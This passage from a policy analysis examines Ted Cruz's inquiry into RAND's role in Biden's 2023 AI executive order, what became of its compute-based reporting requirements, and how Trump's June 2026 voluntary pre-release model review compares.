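| List federal grants and contracts since January 2021 on AI or false information | Whether an existing contract covered the advice |
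| List meetings with federal employees from 1 June to 1 November 2023 | Whom RAND met while the White House was writing the order |
| Provide all documents and research given to the government since January 2021 | The drafts themselves |

The questions about staff have odd gaps. Cruz asked about former officials RAND had hired since 30 October 2023, which excluded Matheny and Jeff Alstott because both had joined earlier. The question about outside pay would have covered AI fellows whose salaries came from the Horizon Institute, but not a researcher whom RAND paid out of an Open Philanthropy gift, because RAND was formally paying the salary.

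Cruz mentioned the $16 million in his letter but did not ask RAND how it had spent the money, which was the central question about the funding. RAND could have answered all five requests in full without addressing it.

Other parts were far too broad. RAND does most of its work for federal agencies, so it could not realistically have compiled a list of every meeting over five months, plus everything it had given the government in nearly four years, within two weeks. A request for anything RAND had sent the White House about section 4 before 30 October 2023 would have been much harder to refuse as too burdensome.

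RAND also didn't have to reply, because Cruz was then the committee's senior minority member and couldn't issue a subpoena on his own. RAND may have answered privately. Its closest public answer was a spokesperson's statement to Fox News a year later, which partly answered the first of the five requests and none of the others.

### Do the letter's claims hold up?

Several of Cruz's claims are wrong or overstated, including his account of Alstott's six recommendations and his descriptions of Open Philanthropy as a "charitable arm" of AI companies and of Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee. Nine months earlier, Politico's story about the House letter had correctly named Moskovitz as Open Philanthropy's financier. Cruz's only source for the trusteeship was a company announcement that was almost a year old.

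The claim about censorship takes up much more of the letter. Cruz argued that the Biden administration had censored Americans on social media with RAND's help, and that the order was a way to do the same with AI.

He began with a quotation about a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". It comes from a dissent, which is not binding, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts. The majority decided that the states and individuals who sued had no standing, so it did not rule on whether the officials had broken the law.

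Cruz had better support for his claim that RAND had studied false information for the government. One Homeland Security contract, from September 2021, was to help the department identify which of its missions were vulnerable to false information. Another, from June 2022, was to plan further research. The department awarded the second without competition, the practice the House members objected to at NIST, but Cruz mentioned this only in passing. Neither contract's description involves removing posts. He also wrote that RAND's report on the metaverse had called for the government to "spy", but the words he quoted were about tracking the spread of false information, which people can also reasonably object to but which isn't censorship.

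RAND's April 2024 paper on generative AI is better evidence for him. The paper suggested that the government consider "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" for AI platforms, or make developers liable for content. Such rules could restrict what a chatbot says. But the paper came out more than five months after Biden signed the order, and it recommended a further step.

The order's reporting requirements had little to do with speech. Section 4.2 did not tell developers what their models could say about politics, vaccines or anything else. In his July letter, Cruz quoted these requirements fairly accurately and objected that they were burdensome and that Congress had never approved them, which is a stronger argument than the one about speech.

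Cruz gave a better basis for the speech claim in an April 2025 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI had listed "offensive or hateful language" and "stereotypical content" among the risks. According to Cruz, a Biden-era memo on federal purchasing had made NIST's framework binding on government agencies. A company that wanted to sell them a chatbot might then have trained it to avoid such language with all its customers. This is a fair concern about indirect pressure, but Cruz offered no evidence that RAND had worked on the guidance.

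Cruz sent the September letter less than eight weeks before the presidential election. He called Kamala Harris the "AI Czar" throughout and wrote that leaders of the organisations he was criticising were funding her campaign. The House members had written about research standards, and their rules would have applied equally to a group without billionaire donors. RAND could have met their objections by winning an open competition and publishing in a journal, but Cruz objected to its connections and politics, which peer review would not have changed.

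The two sets of concerns may have been closer in private. Both of Politico's sources said the House committee's members and staff were worried about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. The six signatories left those worries out of their letter, or at least out of the parts made public, which made the letter stronger.

### Since Cruz became chairman

Cruz took over the Commerce Committee in January 2025, which gave him control of its hearings and a much better chance of getting a subpoena. He doesn't appear to have used a hearing or a subpoena to pursue RAND.

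Cruz had already turned to another group in late 2024. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register as foreign agents. His main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had lobbied American officials and commented on federal AI policy. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 paper whose wording appeared in the order, worked there. Cruz didn't mention that paper in the published extracts, though it would have supported his case better than his complaint that the centre was planning a conference.

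Cruz's April 2025 letter was about the same executive order, but he sent it to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit. The forum had won two federal grants in February 2024 and announced them as a way to advance Biden's order. After Donald Trump rescinded the order, the forum removed the reference to it from the announcement's title. Cruz demanded an explanation by 21 April, along with the forum's communications about the AI Safety Institute. He did not name RAND or Open Philanthropy.

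There seems to be no public congressional inquiry from 2025 or 2026 that names RAND or the standards agency. RAND was courting the new administration. Its spokesperson told Fox News that much of its AI research now dealt with key parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres and energy for AI.

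## What became of the reporting requirements?

The reporting requirements led to one compulsory survey of AI companies, in January 2024, and a proposed regulation that never took effect. Donald Trump rescinded the order behind both on 20 January 2025. The threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law. In June 2026 Trump ordered a federal review of new AI models, which is officially voluntary but has come with more pressure on companies than Biden's rules did.

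### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau described the survey that September in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), but didn't say how many companies had received it or replied. The number that reported is still not public, because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

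The proposed rule would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. For example, a company that intended to start a large run in September would have had to give notice by 15 April. The bureau would then have sent questions about the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

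The bureau also tried to clarify the definition of a large cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded "sparsity", a shortcut that lets chips skip zeros and can double their advertised speed. But it didn't say which number format to use. This mattered for xAI's Colossus, which opened in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers is about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, which puts the cluster just under the threshold of 10^20, but with 8-bit numbers it has nearly twice the threshold speed.

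The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. It expected the paperwork to take them 5,000 hours a year together. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The bureau had a reason to keep its estimate low, but even several times that figure would be a small burden for a company that could afford a training run above the thresholds. This is further evidence against Ted Cruz's argument that the order protected established companies from smaller rivals.

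#### Did any model pass 10^26 operations in time?

In September 2024 the bureau said the threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The first model widely thought to have passed it was xAI's Grok 3. In early January 2025, about two weeks before the rescission, Elon Musk announced that the main stage of its training was complete. The size of xAI's Colossus cluster makes it plausible that Grok 3 passed the threshold, since 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months.

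For most of the time the order was in force, the threshold probably covered planned models but no finished ones. RAND and others had wanted the government to hear about such models before they existed, so this doesn't make the threshold a failure. But the regular reporting system was still a proposal when the first such model arrived. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office without issuing a final rule.

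#### Cloud providers

The Commerce Department published its proposed rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. It would have required American providers to carry out the identity checks and make the reports that Biden's order had called for, and to certify their checks to the department each year. This rule wasn't final when Biden left office either. It was also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so rescinding Biden's order didn't remove the power to require identity checks.

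### Was the Defense Production Act a sound basis?

Critics objected that Biden had stretched a law about military supply to cover AI safety. In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative nonprofit, asked the Commerce Department for records showing which statute allowed the department to demand the reports. The foundation sued for the records on 10 January 2024, according to its complaint, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024). Winning the case would not have overturned the requirements, because the foundation was asking only for documents. No company is known to have challenged the requirements in court.

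The department defended the reporting requirements in the proposed rule, arguing that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was building these models, whether the models were reliable and whether attackers could steal or disable them. The government also had to prepare for enemies using them.

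The first part of this argument is fairly ordinary, since the department had long used the act to survey military suppliers. The last part is weaker, because the government could use it to demand regular safety reports from the makers of almost any product an enemy might misuse. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which would have made a challenge easier. The department would probably have won on its questions about training runs and clusters, but its demand for red-team results was more likely to be struck down.

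### What lapsed and what survived

Trump ended Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a long list of Biden's actions. The reporting duties had existed for under 15 months, and less than a year had passed since the survey. The rescission removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place the Defense Production Act and the Commerce Department's power to survey industry under it. A later president could restart the surveys without asking Congress.

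The provisions on screening synthetic DNA had a longer-lasting effect. The White House science office's framework, published in April 2024, asked sellers to check sequences of 200 or more units at first, and of 50 or more from October 2026. Jeff Alstott had also suggested 50, but the health department's guidance of October 2023 used the same two lengths and timetable, so the match is poor evidence that the figure came from RAND.

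In May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for institutions with federal research money to buy only from sellers that screen orders and customers, the same funding condition Biden had used.

The AI Safety Institute also survived, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it major new models before and after release. Nusca (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* that in May 2026 the center announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before deployment.

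### The threshold in later laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

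In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department also used the figure in a rule restricting exports of the most powerful closed models' weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

### Trump's order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how quickly AI could find weaknesses in software. The order was much milder than what Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had described in May, when he said models should reach the public once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". An earlier outline gave the government 90 days with each model, but Trump postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation, and the final text allowed up to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

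The comparison below uses the text of the new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Section 4.2, October 2023 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Main test for models | Training compute | Cyber capability, measured by a classified process |
| Who decides which models count | Secretary of commerce | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
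| What the government receives | Reports on training, security, model weights and red-team tests | Access to the model |
| Timing | Ongoing, starting with plans for training | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Dangers named | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Computing clusters | Owners must report large ones | No duty |
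| Foreign cloud customers | Commerce must propose reporting rules and identity checks | No provision |
| Licensing | None created | Expressly not authorised |

"Trusted partners" are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model before the general public does. Companies and the government choose them together.

Officials with access to a model can run new tests instead of having to trust that the company's red-team tests were good. But a review just before release comes too late to help with security during training, and the weights could already have been stolen by then. Section 4.2 required companies to report on security while training was still under way or being planned.

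The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble tasks in Biden's order. It also warns that leading developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could leave out important models, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

### How the review has worked since August

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but hasn't published it. Officials presented the document to invited companies a few days later and did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement.

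Unnamed sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, companies must limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Biden's order had only asked companies to describe their security, so on this point the voluntary framework is closer to what RAND had recommended.

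A company could work out for itself, at least roughly, whether it had performed 10^26 operations. The new framework is vaguer, so a company that wasn't at the August meeting may not know what the government is looking for. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the framework's coverage as still unclear in October.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of these records, 28 of which were messages to AI companies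 identifying partners cleared for early access to a model. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already helping to decide who could use new models.

#### Is it really voluntary?

The government had already acted forcefully by then. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers because the government had imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

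A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve companies' releases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

Thierer's phrase fits what happened in June better than it fits the written order, which lets companies refuse. But a company that has just seen a rival withdraw its best products is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. Section 4.2 gave Biden's officials no comparable leverage over a release.

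### Does training compute still identify the models that matter?

There is no official count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and the federal reports that could have supplied a count ended when Biden's order did. The threshold was chosen to pick out the next generation of models, but the main American developers' flagship models have very probably all passed it by now, since xAI seems to have done so almost two years ago and computing has become much cheaper.

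The threshold is also too high because it can miss capable models trained with fewer operations. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third as many operations each year. A model that once needed 10^26 operations would need a 27th as many after three years, or about 4 × 10^24, which is far below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. The computing power used for those longer answers isn't part of the original training run.

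Specialised training causes a similar problem. A company can train a general model further to find software flaws, and this may take relatively few extra operations. Two models with almost the same training compute could therefore pose very different risks to a power grid. Trump's order sensibly deals with this by testing what a model can do.

Training compute is still useful as an early warning, since nobody can test a model's cyber capabilities before the model exists. It is also a rough way to exempt small developers. But officials need to follow it with tests of the model itself. Anderljung and colleagues recommended roughly this combination in 2023.

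### What the aftermath says about RAND's influence

No public document shows that RAND helped with Trump's order. The order doesn't name RAND, but this proves little, because Biden's order didn't either. RAND said in 2025 that it wanted to help the new administration, so a contribution is possible. The records withheld from Protect Democracy include a draft, dated 24 May, of an order on AI security, so part of the drafting history is still secret.

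Cruz inferred RAND's influence from similarities between texts, and the new order is a useful test of that method. By the same reasoning, Trump's review would also look like RAND's work, because government experts examine a model before release and help decide who gets it first. That is closer to the independent assessment Alstott wanted than anything in section 4.2. A simpler explanation is that officials saw models that could break into important systems and wanted to test the next ones early. They might have wanted the same in 2023 without RAND's advice.

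RAND's influence is easier to argue for in the details of Biden's order. Matheny had publicly proposed using the Defense Production Act, requiring reports on computing clusters and setting a threshold of 10^26 operations before Biden adopted all three. Trump's order uses none of them. The threshold survives in state law, probably because its use in a presidential order made it the obvious number to copy. It appeared in California's first bill of this kind, which was introduced just over three months after Biden signed his order and which the governor later vetoed. If the White House got the number from RAND, then RAND had a lasting effect on which companies state laws cover, but other experts had also publicly proposed it in the summer of 2023.
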